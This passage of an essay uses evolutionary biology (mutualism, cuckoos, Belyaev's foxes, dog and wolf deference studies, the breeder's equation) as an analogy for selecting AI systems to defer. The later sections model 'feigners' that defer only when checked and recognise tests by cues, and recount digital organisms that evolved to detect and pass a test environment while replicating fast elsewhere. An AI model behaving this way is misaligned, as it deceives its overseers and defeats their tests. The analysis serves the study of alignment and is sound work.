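Service of this kind lasts only while kb exceeds c. It can end if the partner loses the ability to penalise or reward, because the helper then loses its advantage over its rivals. That partner may keep helping and get nothing back. According to *Strategy Diversity Stabilizes Mutualism through Investment Cycles, Phase Polymorphism, and Spatial Bubbles*, consistent cheating by one side can turn a mutualism into parasitism, and observations of ants living on plants and fungi living on roots support this.

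A species' ability to penalise a partner depends partly on whether it has other partners to turn to. In his model of plants trading carbon for phosphorus with root fungi, Wyatt found that closely related fungi sometimes supply less, because they compete less with one another for the plant's carbon. A plant with many independent suppliers can get more from each of them, and is in a much stronger position than a species with only one supplier, however capable.

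The arrangement can also end when one partner no longer needs what the other provides. Kiers found that soybeans imposed harsher sanctions on their bacteria after the researchers added nitrate, another source of nitrogen. In peas, the relationship lasts until the plant has the nitrogen it needs, then the nodule breaks down and the bacteroids die. The bacteria had not stopped cooperating, but the plant no longer benefited enough from their service to keep supporting them. A species that relied on such an exchange to keep a more capable partner cooperative would have to keep supplying something the partner could not get more easily elsewhere.

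However, a creature that needs its partner less sometimes serves it better. *The interplay between satiation and temptation* reports that well-fed cleaner fish treated real clients better than hungry cleaners did, although they depended less on the next meal. In a further experiment, with plates in place of clients, the well-fed fish behaved better only when the temptation to eat the preferred food was low. When it was high, they cheated too.

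Penalties may not always be necessary to keep one species serving another. In the model in *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, a plant and a single fungus kept trading without penalties because more trade helped both grow, which gave each more to share. But this happened only when a change that harmed one partner also harmed the other. An instruction to stop matters most when obeying it would benefit one side at the other's expense, and in that case mutual benefit from trade gives no reason to obey.

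### Manipulation

The honeyguide that leads people to wax also lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and the hosts raise its chick at a loss to themselves. Soon after hatching, the chick kills the hosts' own young with sharp hooks on its bill. Common cuckoos do much the same to reed warblers, except that the young cuckoo pushes the warblers' eggs and chicks out of the nest. In the model's terms, c is large and k is zero.

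Natural selection works against this service, and many hosts have evolved defences such as throwing out eggs that look wrong. But defences can also have a cost. Suppose warblers lay four eggs, and a female cuckoo replaces one of them with her own. A pair that accepts the strange egg raises no young of its own, while a pair that throws it out can raise three. Suppose also that one in ten of the pairs that reject strange eggs throws out an egg of its own by mistake when no cuckoo has visited. If cuckoos visit a share q of nests, rejection pays when

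3q > 0.1(1 − q),

which means when q is above about 3.2 per cent. Where cuckoos are rarer than that, warblers that accept every egg leave more offspring on average, and the occasional cuckoo profits.

Warblers go on feeding a cuckoo chick even after it has grown much larger than they are. One explanation is that learning what their own chicks look like would be risky, because a pair that learned from a first brood containing a cuckoo would reject its own young in every later year.

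Selection is also usually stronger for better deception than for better detection, because all of a cuckoo's ancestors fooled a host, while many of a warbler's ancestors never met a cuckoo. Newly exploited hosts may not have had time to evolve a defence, and even long-exploited hosts can fall behind when the parasite evolves different eggs.

Other parasites act on the host's body directly. Certain fungi make infected ants climb a plant and bite into it, then kill them and release spores from their bodies. A hairworm grows inside a cricket and, once mature, makes it enter water, where the worm emerges to breed and the cricket often drowns. Resisting at that stage would usually gain the cricket little, because the worm has already ruined most of its chances of reproducing. If one cricket in fifty carries a worm, and the infection has already removed 95 per cent of its expected offspring, a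 variant that resists at the end gains at most 0.1 per cent in average fitness. Even a slight disadvantage in healthy crickets could cancel that gain. Avoiding infection preserves far more offspring, so selection acts mainly on earlier defences.

There is no sharp line between manipulation and mutually beneficial exchange. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia* raises the possibility that some rhizobia chemically alter the plant's metabolism, so that their reproduction no longer depends on how much they benefit the plant. Such a plant would be supporting the bacteria because they manipulate it, much as a cuckoo chick manipulates a warbler into feeding it.

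The warbler and the cricket serve other species without deferring to them. The warbler follows its own tendency to feed whatever begs in its nest, and mistakes another bird's chick for its own. The worm interferes with the nervous system that produces the cricket's behaviour, so the cricket is not choosing to put the worm's aims ahead of its own. In both cases the service depends on an error or intrusion that selection would remove if it could do so without much loss of fitness. Someone who controlled a more capable creature in this way would have to prevent it indefinitely from correcting the error or blocking the intrusion.

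### Dispositions that find a new object

A disposition can also come to be directed at another species without anybody exploiting it. Within hours of hatching, a gosling begins to follow the first large moving thing it sees. In the wild this is almost always its mother, and goslings that stayed close to her were more likely to survive. When the biologist Konrad Lorenz made sure that some goslings saw him first, they followed him instead. Selection had favoured a simple rule that normally picked out the mother but also applied to anything else large and moving that a gosling saw first.

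This is a more serious objection to the argument than rewarded service or manipulation, because a habit of following parents or deferring to leaders might be redirected in the same way. Some of dogs' obedience may come from such a habit, although people have also bred them to obey.

Human children start by obeying their parents and may later obey teachers, officers or priests, often to their own detriment. Some people try to live by the judgement of a god who they believe sees everything they do, so they obey even when no other human is watching. Such obedience fits the definition of deference better than the behaviour of cleaner fish or honeyguides does. People also obey authorities that did not exist when the underlying tendencies evolved, though these authorities are still mostly human or believed to have human-like minds.

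People pay for operations on old cats and carry toads across roads at night, and they may do this in private and expect nothing back. Hare and colleagues' rule could explain some conservation, but it is hard to see what benefit people would get back from a toad. A simpler explanation is that the undiscriminating kindness people show to strangers extends to other species, and that large eyes or cries of pain trigger it.

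People's love for their dogs is a counterexample to the claim that evolved creatures never care about other species for their own sake. It is much weaker evidence that evolved creatures would defer to another species. People who love their dogs still decide what the dogs eat, where they go and whether they may breed, and take them to the vet against their will. Many of the same people eat pigs. A species cared for the way people care for dogs could be comfortable and still have no say in its future.

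The objection also depends on what the creature's ancestors were like. Goslings tend to follow a parent because geese raise their young. Most octopuses never meet their mothers, who die at about the time the eggs hatch, so they have no habit of following a parent that could be redirected to another species. To predict that a creature would redirect its obedience, one would have to know that it already had a tendency to obey and that the other species would trigger it.

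### Whether kindness depends on human details

In a 2022 reply to a more hopeful version of this objection, the AI alignment researcher Nate Soares argued that other minds would probably not become compassionate, even if they grew up among agents with wishes of their own and were rewarded for treating them well. The hopeful version suggests that they might, because human compassion evolved under similar conditions. People are good at detecting those who only pretend to care, so actually caring is a dependable way to convince them. This seems to be supported by the fact that sociopaths have not taken over the human population.

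One of his reasons is that compassion was not the only trait that could have helped our ancestors reproduce. Kind ancestors had more children, presumably because others trusted them and formed alliances with them, but a record of honesty or a mind that others could easily read might have earned the same trust. Human compassion also has many settings, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating provoke anger, and a mind with different settings might not be kind in any sense people would recognise.

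Soares also suggests that empathy may rest on a shortcut in the human brain. If people model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, imagining another person's pain can easily become painful. A mind that represented itself and others differently might learn to predict suffering accurately without being moved by it. A mind that reflected on its own inconsistencies might also decide that kindness had only been a means to something else, and replace it with another means to the same end.

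Evidence from other species supports the first of these reasons. Cleaner fish and honeyguides have kept up elaborate cooperation with other species, and the benefits they get in return are enough to explain it without compassion. The evidence gives less support to the claim that kindness depends on the details of human ancestry, if that claim covers every kind of misplaced care. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for some 300 million years, yet goslings follow people, warblers feed cuckoos, and mammals of several species occasionally nurse the young of other species. Such mistakes seem to be common wherever parents and young recognize each other by simple cues.

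But these cases extend only to animals with parental care, and the behaviour they share is crude. A warbler that feeds whatever gapes in its nest is doing something much simpler than a person who asks what a stranger needs. Soares's reply is therefore convincing for full human kindness but weaker for simple tendencies to feed or follow. Deference might be closer to these simple tendencies, since a creature can defer without working out what is good for the other party. It would still have to recognise whose decisions count, and obey them even when it had strong reasons not to.

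The argument from reflection is harder to test, and in Soares's own examples reflection can either strengthen or weaken kindness. In one, a person who enjoys sneering at opponents has a slight doubt about it, which grows on reflection until the person stops. Reflection has similarly led some people to care about animals they once ate. Soares grants that his specific examples of how an AI might lose its kindness are implausible, and offers them only to show that small differences in how a mind reflects can lead to large differences in what it does. If so, a mind may lose its kindness through reflection, but that is not the default outcome.

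A trait that depends on particular details can still be produced. A rose with fifty petals depends on genetic details that would seldom come together in the wild, but gardeners have bred such roses for centuries by keeping the plants they liked. Deference is harder to breed for because, while gardeners can count petals, nobody can measure how far a creature would defer in situations it has not yet met.

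## What breeding for deference achieves: the arithmetic, foxes and dogs

### How a breeder changes the sum

A breeder can make deference spread even when it costs the animal offspring. In the two-type model, the deferential type loses a fraction c of its offspring and gradually disappears. Suppose a breeder now decides which animals mate, and gives each deferential animal 1 + s times the breeding opportunities of an ordinary one. The deferential type's fitness becomes (1 − c)(1 + s), against 1 for its rival, so it spreads when

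(1 − c)(1 + s) > 1,

which is the same as s > c/(1 − c). With c = 0.02, s has to exceed about 0.0204, so an advantage slightly larger than the cost is enough. The extra chances to mate go to the deferential animals and not to their rivals, because the breeder hands them out herself.

A small advantage spreads deference slowly. If one animal in a thousand is deferential at the start and s is 0.03, the type needs about 740 generations to reach half the population. With s = 0.5 it needs about 18. The advantage must be larger if deferring reduces the number of offspring an animal has. If deferring halves that number, deferential animals need more than twice the breeding opportunities of the others. If it leaves them with no offspring, no value of s will spread the type, but the breeder can still breed from their relatives. Organisations that train guide dogs commonly neuter the working dogs and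 breed from others in the same families.

The size of s also depends on how well the breeder can tell deferential animals from ordinary ones. If she mates only animals that pass a test, 1 + s is the pass rate of deferential animals divided by that of ordinary ones. Pass rates of 90 and 60 per cent give s = 0.5. If ordinary animals pass just as often, perhaps because they behave well while somebody is watching, s is zero and deference declines as it would without a breeder.

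### The breeder's equation

Deference usually comes in degrees, and for traits of this kind animal breeders use a formula called the breeder's equation:

R = h²S.

The selection differential, S, is the difference between the average of the chosen parents and the average of the whole population. The response, R, is how far the average rises from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation between animals that parents reliably pass on to their offspring. If all the differences between animals come from their upbringing, h² is zero and the breeder achieves nothing, however strictly she chooses.

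The formula follows from the Price equation. Dividing that equation's covariance term by the average number of offspring gives S. Offspring inherit, on average, only a fraction h² of their parents' difference from the population average, so the second term subtracts (1 − h²)S, leaving h²S.

Lyudmila Trut's *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) gives realistic figures from a long fox-breeding experiment in Siberia. About 35 per cent of the variation in the foxes' defensive reactions to people was genetic, and the breeders typically let no more than 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females reproduce. Suppose an equally strict breeder scores animals on how readily they stop when told, and the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 40 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. The best 5 per cent of males average 20.6 points above the mean and the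 best 20 per cent of females 14.0, so S, the average for both parents, is 17.3. With h² at 0.35, the next generation's average rises by about 6.1 points.

If nothing else changes, the average passes 70 after five generations, a score that only about one founder in 800 would have reached. But selection usually uses up the variation it works on, so the table shows what happens if S stays the same while heritability shrinks by 15 per cent of its value each generation.

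| Generation | Average score, constant heritability | Average score, shrinking heritability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| 2 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| 5 | 70.3 | 62.5 |
| 10 | 100.6 | 72.4 |
| 20 | 161.1 | 78.8 |

When heritability shrinks, the average never gets much past 80. New copying errors slowly restore some variation. Bringing in animals from outside restores it faster, but they also carry the genes the breeder has been trying to remove.

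Correlated traits can also slow the response, since many genes affect more than one trait. If the most deferential animals are also the worst mothers, c grows as the breeder makes progress and may eventually cancel s. Trut warns that friendliness and similar traits depend on complex systems of genes, and that changing them risks upsetting other parts of an animal's genetic machinery.

### Foxes selected for tameness

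The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the fox experiment in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. He wanted to know whether breeding for behaviour alone would produce the floppy ears, piebald coats and curled tails found in many domestic animals. Trut continued the work after Belyaev died in 1985.

The researchers began testing each pup at one month old. An experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke and handle it, once in a cage and once in an enclosure where it could go to another pup instead. They repeated this monthly until the pup was six or seven months old, and soon afterwards assigned it to one of three classes. Class III foxes fled from people or bit them. Class II foxes let people pet them but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation, the researchers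 had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do.

The researchers selected foxes for breeding only by tameness. *Human Social Evolution* puts the share selected at about the tamest 10 per cent of each generation, which implies nearly the same selection differential as Trut's separate figures for males and females. The researchers did not train the foxes, and most lived in cages with only brief, timed contact with people. To separate the effects of inheritance from those of upbringing, the team also swapped newborn pups between mothers and transplanted embryos.

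By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of pups belonged to the elite. The share was 35 per cent by the twentieth and 70 to 80 per cent by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations. The selected pups also first showed fear at nine weeks or later, compared with six weeks for ordinary farm pups, which gave them longer to get used to people. Their stress hormones also rose later.

These shares allow a rough check on the breeder's equation. Suppose friendliness follows a bell curve and the elite are all the pups above a fixed point on it. The average pup was then 0.92 standard deviations below that point in the tenth generation, when the elite share was 18 per cent, and 0.39 below it in the twentieth, when the share was 35 per cent. The average therefore rose by about 0.05 standard deviations a generation, while the equation with Trut's figures predicts 0.6. It rose slightly faster after the twentieth generation,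 so the variation in friendliness had not run out.

The equation alone predicts that the foxes would change about ten times as fast as they did. The 35 per cent may include genetic effects that offspring do not reliably inherit, and selection may have been less strict in earlier years. To limit inbreeding, the researchers also brought in foxes from commercial farms, which had not gone through the same selection and may have slowed the change.

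The institute also bred a second line of foxes to be aggressive towards people. Some of the physical changes Belyaev associated with tameness appeared in that line too, according to *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome*. Life in cages may therefore explain part of what the experimenters attributed to selection for tameness.

### The foxes' earlier history

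Belyaev's foxes descended from captive-bred animals, though popular accounts often say he turned wild foxes into friendly ones in ten generations. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the founders to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. In 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry. Mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from the mother, was Canadian in all 24 of the experiment's foxes that were tested.

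The Canadian breeders had selected for both appearance and behaviour. Lord and colleagues found no record that the breeders chose foxes for seeking human company, but experts of the time linked docility to having more young, and photographs from 1922 show foxes feeding from a man's hand. Belyaev then favoured exceptionally calm animals as founders. So the rapid change in the first ten generations probably came from existing genetic variation. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the tame and aggressive lines, draws the same conclusion from the speed of the response.

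Most of the critique concerns the domestication syndrome, the set of physical traits that supposedly come with tameness. White patches occurred in 12 per cent of the selected foxes and 1 per cent of the unselected ones, but foxes on Prince Edward Island already had them, and breeders there selected for them. Nobody has shown that tamer foxes within the selected line are more likely to have such traits. Both lines were also small enough for genetic drift to produce large differences between them.

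Later work has largely supported this part of the critique. *Fear and Foxes* accepts the Canadian ancestry and calls the evidence for the syndrome problematic. For *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021) measured 73 skulls from wild foxes and from selected and unselected farmed foxes. The difference between the wild skulls and those of either farmed group was well over twice the difference between the two farmed groups, and the space for the brain was about 7 per cent larger in wild foxes. Farm life seems to have altered the skulls more than Belyaev's selection did.

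The evidence for the behavioural result is stronger. Trut disclosed in 1999 that the founders came from farms and were already tamer than wild foxes. *Human Social Evolution* reports that most of the original foxes still reacted to people with aggression, fear or both, and that only a few were calmer. The photographs are also weak evidence of inherited friendliness, because a fox that takes food from someone it knows may just be used to that person. Lord and colleagues themselves accept that the selected foxes have heritable differences in social development.

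The history does change the estimate of how long taming takes from a wild start. Belyaev's team later tried river otters caught in the wild, and only 8 of 50 contributed to the next generation. Lord and colleagues report that the team gave up on them because so few bred in captivity. A breeder can't select among animals that don't reproduce, so the early generations have to cope with captivity before selection for anything else can make much progress.

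### Tameness and deference

A fox can lose its fear of people without becoming deferential. The fox tests measured whether a pup would approach a person, take food and accept handling. Experimenters never told a fox to stop doing something it wanted to do, so a fox could be classed as elite and still ignore every instruction.

Trut describes the elite foxes as eager to please, but most of the behaviour she reports shows a strong desire for attention. Pups competing for it in an enclosure snarled fiercely at one another. Several foxes escaped for days and all came back, but Trut thinks they probably could not have survived in the wild. The foxes' desire for company may make them easier to train, just as hunger makes a wolf easier to train.

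Selecting for tameness could still raise deference indirectly. If the two traits are equally heritable, the gain in deference equals the gain in tameness times the genetic correlation between them. The correlation is 1 if the same genes affect both traits in the same way, and 0 if the genetic effects on the two traits are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.3, a gain of 6.1 points in tameness would raise deference by 1.8 points. The fox researchers did not measure deference, so the correlation can't be estimated from their results. It could even be negative, since a frightened fox may back away from food when a person shouts, while a tame one keeps eating.

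### Wolves and dogs that grew up alike

Dogs are better evidence because people have lived and worked with them for thousands of years. But a pet dog has also spent its life learning what people want, so comparing it with a wild wolf would not separate inherited differences from learned ones. The Wolf Science Center in Ernstbrunn, Austria, raises wolves and mixed-breed dogs by hand in the same way, then keeps them in packs with daily human contact.

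In *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* (2019), Range, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues tested 15 wolves and 12 dogs from the centre. A rope ran through a tray of food, and the tray moved within reach only if the animal and a familiar trainer pulled the two ends at the same time. If only one pulled, the rope came loose. The trainer could not speak to the animal, look at it or gesture. In half the trials she arrived about three seconds earlier and chose her end first, so the animal sometimes had to use the end it liked less. If it took her end, she stopped cooperating and the trial failed.

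Wolves succeeded in 61.5 per cent of the trials and dogs in 49 per cent, but species made very little difference to success once the researchers allowed for the animals' earlier experience with similar tasks. The wolves were much more willing to take the trainer's rope. Fourteen of the 15 did so at least once, and wolves stole it in 19 per cent of all trials. Only two dogs did, a total of seven times, in less than 2 per cent of trials. The dogs mostly left the trainer's end alone, but they were no better than the wolves at switching to the free end.

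In a second test, the trainer and the animal had to work two trays ten metres apart. Seven wolves and seven dogs took part. The researchers left out two other wolves that had qualified but were uncomfortable with unfamiliar people. After the first tray, the trainer waited five seconds to see whether the animal would set off for the second. Wolves took the lead in 60 per cent of trials and dogs in 35 per cent. When the trainer went first, dogs followed closely in 70 per cent of trials and wolves in 42 per cent. Both species usually got the food from both trays, wolves in 76 per cent of trials and dogs in 67 per cent.

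A dog might follow because it is less sure than a wolf of what to do next. Range and colleagues consider this explanation and cite a follow-up experiment in which dogs and wolves were equally good at judging when they needed a partner. The difference in following is also statistically weak, since it comes from 14 animals and only just passes the usual threshold for significance, while the evidence for the difference in rope-stealing is much stronger.

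Neither test involved an order, and a dog gave up almost nothing by following the trainer. The rope comes closer to a test of deference, because the animal wanted the end that the trainer had. The dogs showed restraint from the start, but the wolves also stole less as the sessions went on, probably because they learned that stealing lost them the food.

### The deferential behaviour hypothesis and its rivals

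From these results, Range and colleagues propose the deferential behaviour hypothesis, which holds that domestication first reduced fear of humans and then favoured deference, because dogs that gave way over food and let people lead would have been safer to live and work with. *Differences in dogs’ and wolves’ human-directed greeting behaviour* (Capitain, Wirobski and colleagues, 2025) defines deferential behaviour as yielding to higher-ranking individuals without challenge. This resembles deference in general, except that it applies to a person only while the dog treats that person as its superior.

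The hypothesis could hold even if early dog owners planned nothing. People may have killed or driven away dogs that challenged them. If this removed one in twenty ordinary dogs before they could breed, but no deferential ones, 1 + s would be 1/0.95, or about 1.053, more than enough to offset a 2 per cent loss of offspring from deferring.

Other comparisons also support the hypothesis. *Deference or sociability* (Capitain, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which dogs were more willing than wolves to accept physical restraint, follow commands and let go of something when a person asked for it. When greeting people, dogs also lick their noses, yawn and show other signs of stress or appeasement more often than wolves do. The dogs may be staying close because the person wants them to, even when they are uneasy, while wolves tend to approach only when they choose to.

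Hypersociability, an exaggerated desire for social contact, could also keep a dog close to people. Geneticists have found that variants linked to Williams-Beuren syndrome, a human condition whose features include extreme friendliness, are more common in dogs than in wolves, though critics have questioned the design of those studies. A dog that mainly wants company will often do what its owner likes without giving any special weight to the owner's decisions.

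In *Tracking the evolutionary origins of dog-human cooperation*, Range and Virányi (2015) had argued earlier for the canine cooperation hypothesis, which holds that dogs inherited their cooperativeness from wolves and came to lose their fear of people more easily. Wolves already hunt, defend territory and raise pups together, so they have to pay close attention to one another. In one experiment, wolves and dogs watched a familiar person either hide a dead chick on a meadow or only pretend to, and both species could tell the difference.

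Inherited cooperativeness and reduced fear can explain why both species solved the rope task with a trainer, but not why the dogs left her end of the rope alone. Range and colleagues, who include both proponents of the canine cooperation hypothesis, say the hypothesis cannot fully account for the difference.

Deference to people might also have come from the way dogs treat one another. *Back to the Future* (Cordoni and Palagi, 2019) reports that low-ranking captive dogs keep away from food a dominant dog has taken, while subordinate wolves openly challenge for it. Wolves need their packmates to hunt, which gives even subordinates some bargaining power. Dogs mostly live on food from people or scavenge alone, so a dominant dog loses little by keeping others away. A dog that has learned to avoid quarrels with stronger dogs may avoid them with people too.

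This possibility makes dogs less useful as evidence of what a breeder can do. Range and Virányi cite estimates that free-ranging dogs make up 76 to 83 per cent of the world's dogs, and for much of the species' history nobody chose which dogs bred. If natural selection among scavenging dogs produced the habit of giving way, people only had to redirect it towards themselves and perhaps strengthen it. The explanations can also each be partly true. A friendly dog that stays near people has more chances to learn what they want, and an unafraid dog can pay attention to them.

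### A quarrel over food

Friendly encounters are a poor test of whether dogs are deferential or sociable, because either trait would lead a dog to stay close and pay attention. The two traits should produce different behaviour when a person objects to what the dog is doing. Capitain and colleagues therefore staged a conflict between the centre's animals and trainers the animals had known for at least half their lives.

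Eleven dogs and 12 wolves learned to pull a rope that brought food through the fence. The trainer held a rope on the other side, with a pulley that let her win easily. In calm trials she looked friendly and said nothing. In conflict trials she leaned forward with an angry expression, protested loudly and told the animal to leave the apparatus alone. If it pulled, she pulled back for three seconds, then either let the animal have the food or took it herself and pretended to eat it. Afterwards she stood quietly by the fence for two minutes. Each animal had five sessions, each with two conflict trials and one calm trial.

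If dogs defer, they should pull less when the trainer objects than when she is calm, and the drop should be larger than in wolves. If they mainly want company, her mild objection should make little difference.

In the calm trials, dogs and wolves pulled for similar proportions of the time they spent near the apparatus, but in the conflict trials dogs pulled less than wolves. Wolves also tugged more often during the conflict and were slower to release the rope, so trainers had to pull against them for longer. Lack of persistence probably doesn't explain the difference. Earlier work had found dogs less persistent at difficult tasks, but they usually kept trying for much longer than three seconds.

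Other results fit deference less well. Dogs approached the apparatus and began pulling sooner than wolves in every kind of trial, and they were no more likely to give up altogether when the trainer protested. An animal refused to come back for the second conflict in only three trials, and all three involved dogs. After the conflict, dogs stayed closer to the trainer than wolves did and looked at her more, as hypersociability predicts. Both species approached her slightly faster after the second conflict, perhaps to make up, though this result was marginal.

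Capitain and colleagues call the results mixed and suggest that the dogs faced conflicting instructions. Training had taught them to pull the rope, and an experimenter's "okay" started each trial, but then the trainer told them to stop. It would make sense for a dog trying to satisfy both people to hesitate, sniff the rope and start again. If so, the experiment could not distinguish a dog that ignored the trainer from one that gave more weight to the earlier instruction. Capitain and colleagues recommend that future studies avoid tasks the animals have already been trained to do.

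The quarrel may also have been too mild. Signs of stress did not increase during the conflict trials, and both species licked their noses, yawned and groomed themselves less after a conflict than after a calm trial. The trainers had avoided screaming or sudden movements so as not to damage their relationships with the animals. Harsher treatment of the wolves is unlikely to explain the result, however. In the earlier greeting study, people had behaved differently with each species. Here the researchers coded the trainers' behaviour from videos with the animal hidden, and found that the trainers used similar tones of voice, posture and gaze with both species.

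I think the experiment gives weak support to the view that dogs defer more than wolves. The difference in pulling is in the predicted direction, but it narrowly passes the usual threshold (p = 0.04), and the study compared many behaviours in just 23 animals. The experiment is even weaker evidence that dogs defer strongly, because most of them kept trying to get the food after a trainer they knew well clearly told them to stop.

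### How far dogs' deference reaches

The wolves and dogs at the centre grow up in the same way, so upbringing can hardly explain the differences between them in who leads and how hard an animal competes with a person for food. These differences are considerable, but hand-rearing was enough to produce wolves that worked with people, sometimes followed them, and gave up stealing when it brought no benefit. Comparing a family dog with a wolf in the forest can make breeding seem to have contributed more than it did, because the two were also raised differently.

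The evidence also covers few people. In the string-pulling test, each animal worked with the trainer it got on with best, and the quarrel over food also involved a trainer it knew well. Dogs seek contact with strangers more than wolves do, but this doesn't show that they obey strangers. Some of the dogs' signs of unease are strongest with less familiar people. A dog that leaves its owner's plate alone may still take food from a visiting child, and we can't tell from these experiments how often that would happen.

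These mixed-breed dogs also don't represent every breed. People have bred some dogs to herd sheep without killing them, and others to guard property or to fight. Lord and colleagues note that breeding from dogs with a desired behaviour can produce a visible change in as few as three generations. A good guard dog obeys its handler but is aggressive towards strangers, so it may defer very reliably to one person and still be dangerous to everyone else.

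Even dogs from friendly breeds bite people, including their owners, when they are frightened or in pain, or when someone reaches for their food. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a scientific opinion on fur farming, describes domestication as changing the thresholds at which animals show their species' typical behaviour, without removing the behaviour. If the same holds for dogs, breeding has made biting rarer by raising the amount of provocation needed, and enough pain or fear can still make a dog bite.

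A breeder could try to extend deference to more situations by adding them to the test, for instance by having strangers give the orders or by putting food in front of a hungry animal. Fewer animals pass with each condition she adds, which makes it harder to find enough parents and keep inbreeding low. In situations she doesn't test, deference improves only to the extent that the same genes affect it there.

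## Why deferential behaviour does not show a deferential motive

A breeder can select only on behaviour she observes, such as whether an animal stops when she tells it to. She can't see why it stops. She treats two animals that stop for different reasons the same, so her selection doesn't favour either reason. The reasons still matter because they affect what the animals will do in situations she hasn't tested.

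### Three reasons for stopping

Suppose a breeder keeps goats that are clever enough to understand why she tests them. She gives each goat a bucket of grain, lets it start eating and then tells it to stop. She breeds from the goats that stop, and moves them to a field beside the orchard. One goat stops simply because she told it to. Another wants offspring, and knows that only goats that stop get to breed. A third wants the orchard's apples, and knows that stopping will get it into the next field. All three stop eating immediately, but they would act differently in other situations.

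| Situation | Goat that defers as such | Goat that wants offspring | Goat that wants apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breeder says "stop" during the test | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| She says "stop" after ruling the goat out as a parent for good | Stops | Keeps eating | Keeps eating |
| She starts breeding from goats that ignore her | Still stops | Ignores her | Ignores her |
| She forbids the orchard, then leaves the gate open one night | Stays out | Stays out if she might find out | Goes in |

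The goat that wants offspring and the goat that wants apples are both feigning deference, because they defer only where somebody would notice and penalise them if they didn't. They behave differently when the gate is open. The goat that wants apples will give up its place among the parents once it can get the apples directly, because being chosen was only a means to reach them.

The breeder could add such situations to her test, for instance by leaving the gate open and watching from the house. This works only if the goats can't tell that she is watching, because a goat that suspects a trap will stay out whether or not it wants to go in.

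An animal can also behave as if it were feigning deference without understanding anything about selection. A goat that has only learned to stop for a woman with a bucket will pass selection every year and ignore the same woman when she shouts at it in the lane.

### The arithmetic of feigning

Suppose true deferrers defer everywhere, and lose a fraction c of their offspring by doing so. Feigners defer only when somebody may be checking, so they lose a smaller fraction, c′. In each generation the breeder's test catches a share e of the feigners, and she doesn't breed from those. All the other animals pass. The extra breeding opportunities that let deference spread at the expense of ordinary animals therefore go to both types and cancel out. Feigners gain on true deferrers if

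(1 − c′)(1 − e) > 1 − c.

With c = 0.05 and c′ = 0.01, this holds as long as e is below about 0.04, so the breeder has to catch more than about 4 per cent of feigners in every generation to stop them from spreading. If she catches none, feigners that start as one animal in a thousand among true deferrers make up half the population after about 167 generations. If she catches 2 per cent, they still reach half, but after about 330 generations. If she catches 10 per cent, feigners that start as half the population fall to one in a thousand in about 108 generations.

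The threshold is this low because true deference only slightly reduces an animal's number of offspring in the example. If deferring everywhere halved that number and feigning reduced it by 5 per cent, the breeder would have to catch more than 47 per cent of the feigners. The threshold also rises if the test wrongly rejects true deferrers. Rejecting 3 per cent of them would raise it from 4 to about 7 per cent in the first example.

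Feigners gain an advantage only by avoiding what true deferrers lose when nobody is checking. A dog that obeys a standing order to leave carcasses alone may eat less and raise fewer pups. But if the breeder provides all the food and arranges every mating, obeying in private may not reduce the number of pups the dog has. In that case c equals c′, and feigners decline if the test detects any of them. If it detects none, only genetic drift changes their share.

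Suppose half the animals are feigners and each test has an independent 4 per cent chance of catching a feigner. About 11 per cent of the animals that pass fifty tests will be feigners. But if the feigners recognise every test by the same sign, such as the breeder's notebook, they can pass them all, and half the animals with a clean record will be feigners however many tests there are.

### Flour beetles and digital organisms

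Feigning is one of many ways a population can meet a breeder's criterion without acquiring the trait she wanted. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, selected whole populations of flour beetles every 37 days, some for having many adults and others for few. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, report that after nine rounds the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size 20.

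Cannibalism was more common in the beetle populations Wade selected for small size than in those he selected for large size. He selected only for the number of beetles, which cannibalism can reduce, as can laying fewer eggs. Cannibalism gives a beetle an advantage over others in its own population, while laying fewer eggs would put it at a disadvantage. Selection within populations and selection between them could therefore both favour cannibalism when Wade selected for small populations, but they worked against each other when he selected for large ones. A breeder who selects only for an outcome is likely to get it in whatever way least reduces the individual's fitness, which is also why feigners gain on true deferrers when c′ is smaller than c.

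Charles Ofria saw something closer to feigning in digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts, describes what happened. Ofria wanted to study how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, so he tried to prevent them from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

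Replication rates stayed constant at first but later began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. They seemed not to replicate at all during the test, so they passed it and then replicated quickly in the main environment.

He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This slowed the rise but did not stop it. Organisms could replicate faster by performing certain tasks, and they now performed those tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and its descendants could then use the task to replicate faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment and eliminating any organism as soon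 as it would have out-replicated its ancestors.

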